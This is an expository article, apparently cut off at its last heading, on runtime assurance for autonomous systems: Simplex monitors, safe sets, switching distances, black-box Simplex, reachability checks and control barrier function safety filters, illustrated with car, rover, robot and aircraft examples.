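# Runtime safety monitors and interlocks for autonomous systems

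## What a safety monitor is and where the idea came from

A runtime safety monitor is a component that checks an automated system while it runs, and overrides the system's controller before the system reaches a state from which harm is unavoidable. Engineers use monitors when the controller is too complex, or changes too often, for anyone to verify it beforehand. The controller might be a neural network flying a drone, a large flight-guidance program or a human operator. Such designs, known generally as runtime assurance, make safety depend on a small set of parts that engineers can examine closely, called the trusted base, rather than on the more capable controller always being right.

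### The control loop and what a monitor adds

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a chemical reactor or an infusion pump. Sensors measure some of the plant's variables, and software turns the readings into a state estimate, which may include position, speed or temperature. A controller uses that estimate to compute a command, and actuators such as motors, valves or rudders carry it out. The sensors then measure the plant's response, and the loop repeats, often many times a second.

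The software can access the plant only through this loop. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a model car on a track between two walls. The software receives only distance readings from the sensors and cannot detect a collision directly, so if a sensor has failed, it may treat the car as safe because of a false reading.

Runtime assurance puts new parts between the controller and the actuators. The original controller, which is unverified, becomes the primary controller and normally runs the system. A monitor checks the state estimate and the primary controller's proposed command. A fallback controller, simple enough to verify, supplies a safe alternative, which may be as crude as full braking. A switch sends one of the two commands to the actuators. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues,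 2022) describes the added mechanism as a function that takes the current state x and the desired command u_des and returns u_act, the command the actuators receive. The function is meant primarily to keep the system within its safety rules and, subject to that, to keep u_act as close to u_des as possible.

The most basic version, the Simplex architecture, passes control entirely from the primary controller to the fallback. A safety filter instead alters an unsafe command, usually as little as possible.

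The primary controller can be a person, such as the pilot in the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision system. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* begins with a patient who, after major surgery, may press a button on an infusion pump to get more morphine, which can kill. No one can verify a patient's behavior, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Sha finds the same structure in airliners, where a flight-guidance system too complex to be certified at the highest software level directs an autopilot that is certified at that level.

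### Interlocks, protection systems and monitors

An interlock is an older and simpler device that blocks an action unless a stated condition holds. In a lift, for example, interlocks prevent the car from moving while its doors are open and keep the doors shut while the car is moving. In nineteenth-century railway signal boxes, metal bars between the levers stopped a signaller from clearing two conflicting routes. Interlocks of this kind do not need to predict how the machine will move, and they do not steer it.

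Blocking an action does little to help a reactor that is already overheating, so the process industries use safety instrumented systems for such cases. These systems have their own sensors, a logic solver and final elements such as shut-off valves. If the temperature passes a preset limit, the logic solver closes the valve that feeds in the heating fluid. Designers keep these systems independent of the ordinary control system. They must bring the plant to a safe state within the process safety time, the limited period before the accident would occur. The international standard for the process sector, IEC 61511, dates from 2003.

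A shutdown system works because the plant is safe once it has stopped, a property engineers call fail-safe. An airliner in cruise and a walking robot in mid-stride are not fail-safe in this sense, so something has to keep controlling them after the monitor cuts off the primary controller. Unlike a shutdown system, a monitor with a fallback controller takes over and flies, steers or balances the machine, sometimes for only a few seconds, and in many designs then hands control back.

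### Simplex

Simplex, the architecture that gave the field much of its vocabulary, began as a way to upgrade industrial control software while the plant kept running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They give the example of a research department that had improved a process and proved the improvement on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left the company, and the last attempt to modify them had taken the whole process down.

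The standard protection at the time was replication, which meant running the same software on several computers and using the majority output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a design error, since every copy contains the error. Voting also produces what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes the upgraded ones. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

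Simplex drops the requirement that redundant controllers agree. Two controllers may issue quite different commands as long as both meet the stated requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. Comparing outputs is therefore a poor safety test, so the other computers monitor the controlled system and check whether it stays within its limits. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced by a small cart moving along a track. Audience members could rewrite the control software as it ran and insert any bug they liked. The builders reported that these changes could improve the balancing but never degrade it. They give no count of trials, so the demonstration illustrates the principle but does not measure reliability.

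Sha (2001) returned to the subject in the magazine *IEEE Software*, in an article with the title "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The article takes on a common belief, that diverse software is robust software. The usual form of diversity is to have separate teams write several versions of the same program and let them vote, in the hope that they will not all make the same mistake. The objection is the cost. The University of Illinois' lecture *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which draws on Sha's slides, assumes that complexity breeds bugs, that the last few bugs are the hardest to find, and that every project has a finite budget. It then adopts a simple formula for the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing:

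R = exp(−kCt/E)

Here C is the program's complexity, E is the effort put into it and k is a constant. If one program gets all the effort and fails on average once in ten years, its chance of getting through a year without failing is about 90 per cent. Splitting the effort equally between three versions that vote makes each version three times as likely to fail in any short period, and lowers the chance that at least two of them last the year to about 83 per cent. If half the effort goes into the complex program and half into a backup with a tenth of the complexity, the chance that at least one of them lasts the year is above 99 per cent.

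These figures assume that the versions fail independently and that the switch between program and backup never fails. The formula is also an assumption made for convenience, and the lecture gives no data to support it. Still, it shows why Sha preferred one simple backup to several equally complex versions. The backup only has to meet the critical requirements. In the lecture's example of power steering, a mechanical linkage still turns the wheels if the power fails, although steering becomes heavy.

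### The sorting example

Sha explains the principle using the example of a system that sorts lists. Correct sorting is critical, while speed is only desirable. The engineers have two programs. One is bubble sort, a slow textbook method that they have formally verified, meaning they have proved mathematically that it works. The other is a complicated fast sort that they could not verify.

The system gives the list to the fast sort first. The two programs run in separate virtual machines, so a fault in one cannot corrupt the other. The fast sort can touch the list only through a small verified component that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. Without this restriction, a faulty program could delete every item that was out of place and return the rest in order.

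When the fast sort finishes, the same component makes one pass through the result to check that each item is in order relative to the next. For a million items, this takes about a million comparisons, while bubble sort may need around 500 billion. The design depends on the fact that checking an answer can take far less computation than finding one.

The fast sort might also never finish, so a timer, set from the speed its developers promised, limits how long it can run. If time runs out or the check fails, bubble sort sorts the data instead.

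The final output is correct whatever the fast sort does. Sha points out that the proof holds for any sorting component, including a human being. The worst-case running time is also known. It is the timer's limit plus the time taken by the check and by bubble sort. If the engineers later verify a faster method than bubble sort, the worst case gets shorter.

### Why control is different

The sorting system checks an answer before using it, a technique that software engineers call a recovery block. A monitor for a flight controller or a robot often has no comparable test to run. A program can check exactly whether a list is in order, but the right rudder angle in a gust has no exact definition, and several different angles may be acceptable. Recovery is also harder, because a bad steering command has already moved the vehicle once the actuators have carried it out, while a bad sort leaves the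 original items available for bubble sort to start again.

Sha's solution is to test where a command would lead, rather than whether it is correct. The monitor allows a command, even a poor one, if the fallback controller can still handle the resulting state, and rejects it if it might lead to instability.

Crenshaw works this out for a dot that moves along a line towards a wall 50 metres from its starting point. The primary controller always commands full speed, 1 metre per second. The fallback controller always commands a stop, and from full speed the dot needs 3.5 metres to stop. The monitor decides once a second. At 45 metres, another second at full speed would take the dot to 46 metres, and braking would then end at 49.5, just short of the wall, so the monitor lets the command through. At 46 metres, another second would take the dot to 47, and braking would then end at 50.5, beyond the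 wall. The monitor therefore switches to the fallback at 46 metres, and the dot stops at 49.5.

The dot was 4 metres from the wall at the moment of the switch and had broken no rule. A monitor that waited for a violation would have acted too late. The monitor has to check whether the fallback can still recover the system after the next command, a condition that the mathematics of safe sets defines exactly.

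### The Boeing 777

Sha's main example from practice is the Boeing 777, an airliner whose pilots fly it through computers. FlightGlobal describes three digital primary flight computers and four mainly analogue units that drive the control surfaces. This redundancy guards against hardware faults, but Sha focuses on the software, which contains two sets of control laws, the rules that turn pilot inputs and sensor data into movements of the control surfaces. The normal set, which Boeing wrote for the 777, gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary set derives from the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha's design rule is that the aircraft, while flying under the normal laws, should stay within the region where the secondary laws could keep it stable.

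The 777 only partly matches Simplex. Air Facts Journal, describing airliner control modes in general, says that the degraded mode, which Boeing calls secondary, uses simplified data and loses many functions. A direct mode below it sends the pilot's inputs straight to the control surfaces. The 777 drops to secondary mode when its flight computers can no longer support normal mode, so it is responding to lost capability. The monitor in Crenshaw's example instead predicts where a healthy-looking command would lead and acts on that prediction. The 777 is therefore good evidence that a manufacturer will pair a sophisticated controller with an older, simpler one, but weaker evidence for predictive monitors.

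### Why testing is not enough

Engineers need the extra parts because they cannot practically test the primary controller for long enough to trust it on its own. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation requires the gravest failures to be "extremely improbable", a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion flight hours. Even with no failures, a test programme would have to run for about three billion hours to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below that limit. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need some 340 years, and a significant change to the software would put the earlier results in doubt.

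Even that calculation assumes that test conditions match those in service. *Design for Validation* (1991), a paper on flight-critical computing, describes a Boeing 767 that glided without power for four minutes in 1983. Its computerised engine control had been running the engines slowly to save fuel. Ice built up, the engines overheated, and the pilot had to shut both down. The control was saving fuel as its designers intended, but low engine speed was harmful in those particular conditions. A test programme finds such a problem only if it happens to include that combination of engine speed and conditions.

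Mathematical proof avoids the problem of test hours, but it works best on simple systems. In *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) chose techniques they could fully characterise mathematically over more powerful ones they could study only through simulation and testing. With a monitor, engineers can follow this policy for the trusted base and still use a powerful controller outside it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof does not get harder as the primary controller grows, and that nobody has to repeat it when that controller changes. They add that a monitor should raise confidence in a system, but its builders still need some confidence in the primary controller.

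### What the guarantee says

The guarantee holds if the system starts in a state that the fallback can handle, every part of the trusted base works, and the model behind the monitor's decisions matches the real plant closely enough. The system will then obey the safety rules that the monitor enforces whatever the primary controller does, even if it freezes, issues random commands or follows an attacker's instructions.

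Each condition can fail. Hobbs and colleagues say that when the real system departs significantly from its model, guarantees based on the model no longer hold. The rules cover only what the system can observe and what its developers thought to include. Crenshaw notes that the early Simplex pendulum tolerated bad control software but could not have stayed upright with a faulty sensor.

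## When the monitor must take over

To prevent an accident, the monitor must switch to the fallback before the system leaves the set of states from which the fallback can still recover. Intervening earlier than necessary wastes the primary controller's abilities. Engineers can use an exact definition of that set of states to derive a switching rule and prove that it works.

### Allowed states and safe states

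The state of a system, written x, is the list of numbers a model needs to predict what happens next, such as a car's position and speed. Engineers write each safety rule as a function of x whose value must not fall below zero. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft flying in formation at the same height, which must stay at least 30 metres apart, so the function is their distance in metres minus 30. The constraint set, C, contains every state that obeys all the rules at that moment.

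A state can be in the constraint set even when a later violation is unavoidable. If the second aircraft is 31 metres from the first and closing fast, it may have no turn, climb or descent left that would prevent one.

The safe set leaves such states out. Its definition relies on a property called forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts inside the set, and runs under that controller, never leaves it. A safe set, S, is a forward invariant set that lies entirely within the constraint set:

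S ⊆ C, and if x(t₀) ∈ S, then x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

Under this definition, whether a state is safe depends on the controller. For example, a fallback that brakes hard can rescue a car from states in which a gentler one would fail. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve within the limits of the system's actuators. Outside the kernel, no controller can prevent a violation. The safe set of a particular fallback is usually smaller, because designers choose fallbacks for simplicity. A different controller could rescue the system from a state inside the kernel but outside this smaller set. The installed fallback could not, so the monitor has to act before the system reaches such a state.

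### The stopping boundary

Take a car at distance d from a wall, approaching at speed v, with a fallback that brakes at a constant rate b. After t seconds of braking its speed is v − bt, so it stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/2b. It stops short of the wall, or just touching it, if d is at least v²/2b. Engineers can write this condition as a single function:

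h = 2bd − v² ≥ 0

The car is on the boundary of the safe set when h is zero, and further inside as h grows. The set is forward invariant under braking because h stays constant until the car stops. The distance d shrinks at rate v, so 2bd falls at rate 2bv. The speed falls at rate b, so v² also falls at rate 2bv, and the two changes cancel. When the car stops, v is zero and h equals 2bd, so if h was not negative at the start, d is not negative and the car has not passed the wall.

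Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for a braking rate of 1. The car in this model cannot steer, so no controller can do better than full braking. The fallback's safe set is therefore also the viability kernel. They also cite Nagumo's theorem, a general test for systems whose equations are smooth enough. The set where h ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any point where h = 0, so engineers need to check only the boundary.

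### The boundary with a delay

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the fallback slows it at 6 m/s². Braking alone takes 20²/(2 × 6), or 33.3 metres.

That figure holds only if the brakes respond instantly. In practice, there is a delay between the last sensor reading that lets the primary controller stay in control and the moment the brakes take effect. This example allows 0.3 seconds to cover the wait for the next reading, the computation and the lag in the brakes. The primary controller could issue any command during that time, so the monitor allows for the worst one, full acceleration at 3 m/s².

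- Distance covered during the delay: 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 3 × 0.3² = 6.1 m
- Speed when the brakes bite: 20 + 3 × 0.3 = 20.9 m/s
- Braking distance from that speed: 20.9²/(2 × 6) = 36.4 m
- Total: 42.5 m

The monitor must therefore switch at about 42.5 metres. If it waited until 33.3 metres, the brakes might not take effect until the car was 27.2 metres from the wall, and the car would hit it at about 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h. Worn brakes or errors in the measured speed or distance would require an earlier switch.

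For a delay τ and a worst-case acceleration a, the switching distance is

D(v) = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b

At 10 m/s this comes to 13.0 metres. Some designs use a simpler rule and call the fallback whenever h falls to a fixed margin ε. The car needs a margin of about 110, in the units of h, at 20 m/s but only about 56 at 10 m/s. A fixed margin large enough for 20 m/s would make the car brake at 17.5 metres when travelling at 10 m/s, 4.5 metres sooner than necessary.

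With a margin ε, the fallback should run when h ≤ ε. In their June 2022 manuscript, Hobbs and colleagues write h ≥ ε, which would run the fallback deep inside the safe set and leave the primary controller in control at the edge. They say in the text that the fallback should act near the boundary, so the sign is evidently a misprint. Their matching condition for simulated recoveries has the same error, since it triggers the fallback when the simulated recovery is comfortably safe.

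The same worst-case accounting works for quantities other than distance. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) applies it to the battery of a small rover that must never run out of power. The rover has no map, so its fallback is to retrace its path to the last charging station it passed. At each decision, the monitor adds up the most energy that any controller could use before the next decision, the energy needed to retrace the distance covered in that time, the energy needed to turn round, and the energy already spent since the station, with an allowance for imperfect retracing. It switches to the fallback once the battery holds no more than this total.

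In a simulated run, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and reached the station with 0.07 left. It had turned back almost as late as it could, but Phan and colleagues had set the allowance for imperfect retracing to zero, so a real rover would need a larger reserve.

### The Simplex guarantee and its proof

In each control cycle, a Simplex monitor passes the primary controller's command if the predicted next state lies in the safe set S, and otherwise calls the fallback. This guarantees that a system that starts in S will be in S at every later cycle, and so will obey every safety rule at those moments.

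The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the first cycle and that if it holds at any cycle, it holds at the next. The claim holds at the first cycle because the system starts in S, by the first assumption.

Now suppose the system is in S at some later cycle. If the monitor passes the command, it has predicted that the next state will be in S. The prediction holds if the monitor's state estimate is correct, the model matches the plant, and the actuators carry out the command that the monitor checked. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback acts. Engineers verify the fallback by establishing that S is forward invariant under it, so the next state is in S, provided the check and the switch finish in time and the actuators carry out the fallback's commands. In both cases the system is in S at the next cycle, which completes the proof.

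The proof does not depend on how the primary controller chose its command, but it covers only the moments when the monitor checks. Between two checks, a fast vehicle could break a rule and return to an allowed state, and a primary controller might change its command. Phan and colleagues describe a two-part test that addresses both problems. Every state the system could reach before the next check must be in the constraint set, and every state it could be in at the next check must be one from which the fallback can recover.

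A test of this kind can enforce a rule that something must never happen, but not a requirement that something must eventually happen, such as reaching a destination, because at any moment the system might still do so later. Phan and colleagues avoid this problem for the rover by adding a deadline, so the monitor can check whether enough time remains for the fallback to visit all the targets.

### Safe sets computed in advance and checked by simulation

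A single formula describes the car's safe set, but most machines have no such formula. Engineers can either work out a safe set before the system runs or test individual states while it runs.

To compute a set of safe states in advance, designers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and falls for as long as the fallback is in control. The states below a given energy level form a forward invariant set, since the system cannot leave it under the fallback's control. Hobbs and colleagues work through the example of a weight on a damped spring whose position and speed must each stay between −1 and 1. Their function gives an ellipse of safe states that covers about 69 per cent of the permitted square. The monitor can then check a state with one short calculation, but it rejects some recoverable states. For machines with many state variables, the set may be far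 too small or impossible to compute.

Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback for a limited time from the predicted next state. It accepts the command if every simulated state obeys the rules and the last one lies in a terminal set, a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe forever. Terminal sets usually come from knowledge of the machine. For example, a car can park, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear air, and a spacecraft can follow an orbit that keeps its distance. Because the simulation ends in such a state, simulating a few seconds can support a guarantee with no time limit.

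The two methods work well together. In the spring example, the ellipse can be the terminal set, and simulation then finds more states from which the fallback can reach it. A larger terminal set shortens the simulation needed at run time. Simulation is also easier to adapt, since engineers can update the model's parameters without computing a new set.

A simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. It also produces a series of points, and the machine could break a rule between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider closely spaced points good enough for most practical purposes, though strict proof requires a bound on what can happen between them.

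### Black-box Simplex

Both methods still depend on a fallback that keeps the system safe. For a group of robots or aircraft, the best recovery planner available may be a neural network or a numerical optimiser that nobody can verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove the fallback correct by checking each of its plans before relying on it.

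The monitor stores one plan, a sequence of commands that it has checked and found safe. In each cycle, the primary controller proposes a single command, and the unverified fallback planner builds a sequence that begins with that command and continues with a recovery. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the new sequence is safe indefinitely, it replaces the stored plan. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays. The actuators then receive the first command of the stored plan, and the remaining commands move up one place. When only one command remains, the system repeats it indefinitely, so the plan must end with a command that is safe to repeat, such as stopping or flying straight on diverging paths.

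Safety again follows by induction. The system starts with a safe plan. After it carries out one step, the rest of the plan is still safe, and the monitor replaces the rest only with another safe plan. If the planner produces nonsense or nothing, the system can still safely follow the stored plan.

This proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every new plan, which would be safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem, on transparency, that the primary controller keeps control throughout if each of its commands leaves a way to recover, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

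In simulated tests of the design, robots started evenly spaced around a circle and moved to the opposite side. With seven robots, the planner once proposed paths that crossed. The monitor rejected them, and the stored plan brought the robots to safety. In a harder test with twelve robots, the monitor fell back on stored commands ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

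The other case study used simulated F-16 fighters. The recovery planner consisted of neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu is usually tested with two aircraft, and Mehmood and colleagues adapted it to larger groups. In a test with three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when the networks ran alone. Anything within 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Under black-box Simplex, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, more than the required separation of 1,500 feet (about 460 metres).

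With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but overcautious, keeping the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. The monitored version allowed a separation of 1,600 feet and much straighter routes. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone again failed to keep them apart. The monitored aircraft came no closer than 1,500.5 feet and flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

These results show that checking can turn unreliable planners into a safe system when the model is right. The simulations do not test a wrong model, and a margin of half a foot would give little protection in real flight. The check may also be too slow. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. In the two seconds between decisions, a single laptop simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could cover about seven seconds of flight for each, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes.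 If the check runs out of time, the aircraft remain safe, but the primary controller loses control of them.

Stored plans also cannot correct for a gust, because they are fixed lists of commands. Uncertainty about the aircraft's position therefore grows as the plan runs, so the monitor has to check all the states the plan might lead to. A verified fallback may avoid this problem if it reads the sensors.

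### Checking every possible future

Reachability analysis computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a given time, allowing for bounded uncertainty in the measurements, the model and the surroundings. A single simulation follows only one of the possible trajectories. If the computed region contains no forbidden states, the system cannot enter one during that time as long as the uncertainties stay within their bounds.

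Mehmood and colleagues tried this on their seven robots, and each check took about 2 milliseconds. The calculation is easy for these robots because their equations of motion are linear. It is much slower for most machines, so engineers traditionally do it at the design stage.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, fit the calculation into the control cycle of a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their algorithm encloses the car's possible states over the next second in a chain of boxes, and has 25 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle to do so. It computes a coarse chain first, then halves its time step and computes a finer one if time remains. A coarse chain can only be too large, so stopping early can trigger an unneeded intervention but does not hide a danger that the model contains. If the boxes meet a wall, an obstacle or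 the predicted path of another car, a switch hands control to a fallback that steers towards open space.

This check assumes that the primary controller's command stays fixed for one second and tests whether the car would hit anything. Unlike the check in the Simplex proof, it does not test whether the fallback could recover afterwards. Musau and colleagues chose one second because the car could stop in that time from the speeds they used. They did not verify the fallback, and they ran the software on ordinary Linux, which can miss deadlines. The analysis is rigorous for the model over the next second, but the car as a whole does not have the Simplex guarantee.

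Their tests without a fallback also show that the check can predict collisions poorly. A controller that steers towards the widest gap had the fewest crashes of the three tested, yet the check rated a relatively small share of its commands as safe. This controller often drove close to walls and then turned away, but the check ignores the later turn because it assumes each command stays fixed for a second.

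### Giving control back

An unlatched monitor returns control to the primary controller as soon as the switching condition clears. A latched monitor waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed delay, a particular state or permission from a person. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is latched because it holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

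Returning control early can cause chattering, in which control flips rapidly back and forth, although it does not weaken the safety proof, since the primary controller's next command must pass the same test as any other. In the car example, suppose the monitor has just switched at 20 m/s and the primary controller is still commanding full acceleration. Each tenth of a second of braking adds about 27 centimetres of slack between the car and its switching distance. The primary controller would use that up in less than a hundredth of a second after regaining control. An unlatched monitor would therefore make the brakes pulse for most of the approach, which is uncomfortable for passengers and wears out the actuators. Lag in the brakes could also undermine the assumption that they carry out each command in time.

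The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means the primary controller must meet a stricter condition to regain control than to keep it. Musau and colleagues require 30 consecutive safe cycles, or 1.5 seconds, before the primary controller can resume. Designers can also blend the two controllers' commands gradually, or use optimisation to correct the primary controller's command instead of replacing it.

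Returning control to the primary controller is especially useful when that controller can improve while the system is in service. Mehmood and colleagues mention an earlier example, Neural Simplex, which retrains a neural-network controller during operation and protects the system with a fallback verified in advance. The induction proof still holds after retraining, but it does not guarantee that the retrained network will need fewer interventions.

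### Choosing among several fallbacks

One fallback may recover from states where another would fail. If a system has several, a state is safe when at least one of them works, so the monitor can leave the primary controller in charge until just before the last one would fail. Hobbs and colleagues report that the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system has a single manoeuvre, rolling to level wings and then pulling up, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine.

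Fallbacks can also conflict with one another. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. One modular design described by Hobbs and colleagues deals with the most urgent danger first, so it may avoid the ground by leaving the permitted airspace. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs much more to develop.

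In other systems, one fallback depends on another. The rover that Phan and colleagues studied has separate software for choosing destinations and for steering. When the destination software sends the rover to recharge, the rover must get back within a fixed energy budget. Only the steering fallback guarantees this, so both parts have to switch to their fallbacks together.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give rules for choosing among fallbacks on a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. The slower fallback, at 1 metre per second, can recover from more states, but the faster one, at 1.5 metres per second, usually finishes sooner. Before the robot runs, they compute the states each fallback can safely recover from for a range of bends in the path, which takes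 about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. While the robot runs, the monitor keeps only the states that are safe for every bend the robot may meet during recovery.

The primary controller keeps control as long as at least one fallback can recover from the predicted state. When none can, the monitor hands control to the fallback that most recently qualified. During a recovery, control can pass only to a fallback with a shorter worst-case recovery time, so the system cannot switch between fallbacks endlessly. The primary controller resumes once the robot is well inside a region around the path where the fallback is stable. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, in a 50-millisecond cycle.

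Jäger and colleagues tested the rules by reversing the primary controller's steering. In an idealised simulation that used the same equations as their safe-state calculations, predicting one cycle ahead was enough. Across four sets of 1,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. Having both fallbacks let the primary controller drift only slightly further before the switch, an average of 0.44 metres compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the single fallbacks.

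On the real robot, predicting one cycle ahead led to maximum deviations of 5.4 to 11.4 metres on circular tracks, far beyond the one-metre limit. Predicting ten cycles ahead, or half a second, kept the robot within the limit when it had either fallback alone. With both available, it exceeded the limit three times, by up to 11 centimetres, after control had switched directly to the faster fallback. Only predicting fifteen cycles ahead kept every configuration within the limit, with a maximum deviation below 0.69 metres. There were no violations in 70 interventions at that setting, which at 95 per cent confidence still allows a failure rate of up to about 4 per cent.

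In a final test on an urban track, the primary controller was a neural network trained on a human driver's example. The monitor predicted twelve cycles ahead and intervened three times in three runs, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. Jäger and colleagues found a workable prediction time by experiment, because their model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. They propose to include these effects in the advance computation, so that a proven bound can replace the tuned value.

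## Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

A Simplex monitor can only pass a command or discard it, so when a driver asks for slightly too much speed near a wall, it brakes fully. A safety filter instead sends the actuators a safe command close to the proposed one. The same driver would feel the car hold back a little at first and brake fully only at the edge of the safe set.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compare the two designs in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. A switch at the boundary is the least restrictive in principle because it doesn't intervene until the last moment, but it can chatter when the primary controller keeps pushing towards the boundary. A filter that recalculates the nearest safe command in every cycle corrects more smoothly, but it must also know how each available command would change the safety margin.

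### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, combined with a limit on how fast h may fall. Nagumo's theorem requires only that h does not fall where it is zero. A filter could enforce that everywhere, but the car could then never use up any of its margin. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a limit that tightens as h shrinks:

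dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set, h can fall quickly. On the boundary, α(h) is zero, so h cannot fall and the system stays in the set. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant called the gain. With this choice, h decays no faster than exponentially at rate γ.

The filter also needs a model of how commands affect the state. Ames and colleagues assume that the equations of motion have the form

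dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state, u is the command, f(x) is the rate at which the state would change if the command were zero, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of command. The rate of change of h is then ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), where the gradient ∇h(x) lists how much h changes with each state variable. In every cycle, the filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all u in U

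subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

U is the set of commands the actuators can carry out, u_des is the primary controller's command, and ‖u − u_des‖ is the size of the change. The solution, u_act, is the command the actuators receive. If u_des already meets the condition, the filter does not change it.

This is a quadratic program when the limits on u are linear, because the quantity to minimise is quadratic in u and the safety condition is linear in u. Computers solve such problems quickly. Ames and colleagues mention walking robots and scale-model cars whose controllers solved them 200 to 1,000 times a second.

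Their main example is adaptive cruise control, which they tested in simulation. The program treats the driver's chosen speed as a goal it may relax and the distance to the car ahead as a condition it must meet. If the car ahead is slower than the chosen speed, the program lowers the speed to keep the distance.

### The gain

For the car approaching a wall, dividing the earlier function by 2b gives h = d − v²/2b, the distance in metres that would be left after full braking. The command u is the acceleration. Since d falls at rate v and v changes at rate u, dh/dt is −v − vu/b, and the barrier condition becomes

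u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

At 50 metres and 20 m/s, with a braking rate b of 6 m/s², h is 16.7 metres. A gain of 1 per second gives a limit of 6 × (16.7/20 − 1), or −1 m/s², so the car must already brake. A gain of 2 gives a limit of +4 m/s², which does not yet restrict this car because it can accelerate at only 3 m/s². With a single command, the quadratic program returns the smaller of the requested acceleration and the limit.

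A higher gain makes the filter correct later and more forcefully. If the primary controller holds 20 m/s, the filter first intervenes at 53.3 metres with a gain of 1 and at 43.3 metres with a gain of 2. As the gain grows, the filter behaves more like a switch at the boundary.

A high gain also leaves less room for delay. The barrier condition has to hold at every instant, but a computer checks it at intervals and the brakes take time to respond. With a gain of 10, the filter would allow full acceleration at 20 m/s until the car was 36.3 metres from the wall. After the 0.3-second delay in the earlier example, the car would be 30.2 metres away and would need 36.4 metres to stop. With a gain of 2, the filter would stop allowing full acceleration at 48.3 metres, leaving 42.2 metres after the delay, which is enough to stop.

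### When no safe command exists

The car's filter always has a solution because h is derived from the car's real braking limit. As h approaches zero, the filter requires at most 6 m/s² of braking. A less careful choice of h can require more braking than the car can produce, which leaves the filter without a solution.

Suppose an engineer requires that the car's speed in metres per second never exceed its distance from the wall in metres. The car would then have to slow down as it approached the wall. At 20 metres and 20 m/s, the distance is shrinking by 20 metres every second, so the speed would have to fall by 20 m/s every second, but the brakes can reduce it by only 6 m/s every second. The quadratic program then has no solution, and no command the software sends can preserve the guarantee.

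Ames and colleagues give a general way to build a barrier function for rules about quantities that a command affects only indirectly, as acceleration affects distance by changing speed. They warn that the method may fail when commands have limits, and they leave that case open. Ten years later, Wang and colleagues still list limits on commands as a complication in designing barrier functions.

Actuator limits can also prevent the filter from recovering after a disturbance. If a disturbance pushes the system slightly outside the safe set, h becomes negative and the barrier condition requires it to rise, so the filter steers the system back if the actuators have strength to spare. The car outside its safe set would have to brake harder than 6 m/s², which it cannot do. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory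 to systems whose equations differ from the model and gives conditions under which the filter's command changes smoothly with the state.

A filter can also keep the system safe but stop it from finishing its task. If a robot's goal lies behind a wide wall, the filter removes the part of each command that points into the wall. The robot slides along the wall to the point nearest the goal and stays there. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes this problem. The point where the robot stops is a "stable" equilibrium because the robot returns to it after a small push.

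### Barrier functions built from a fallback

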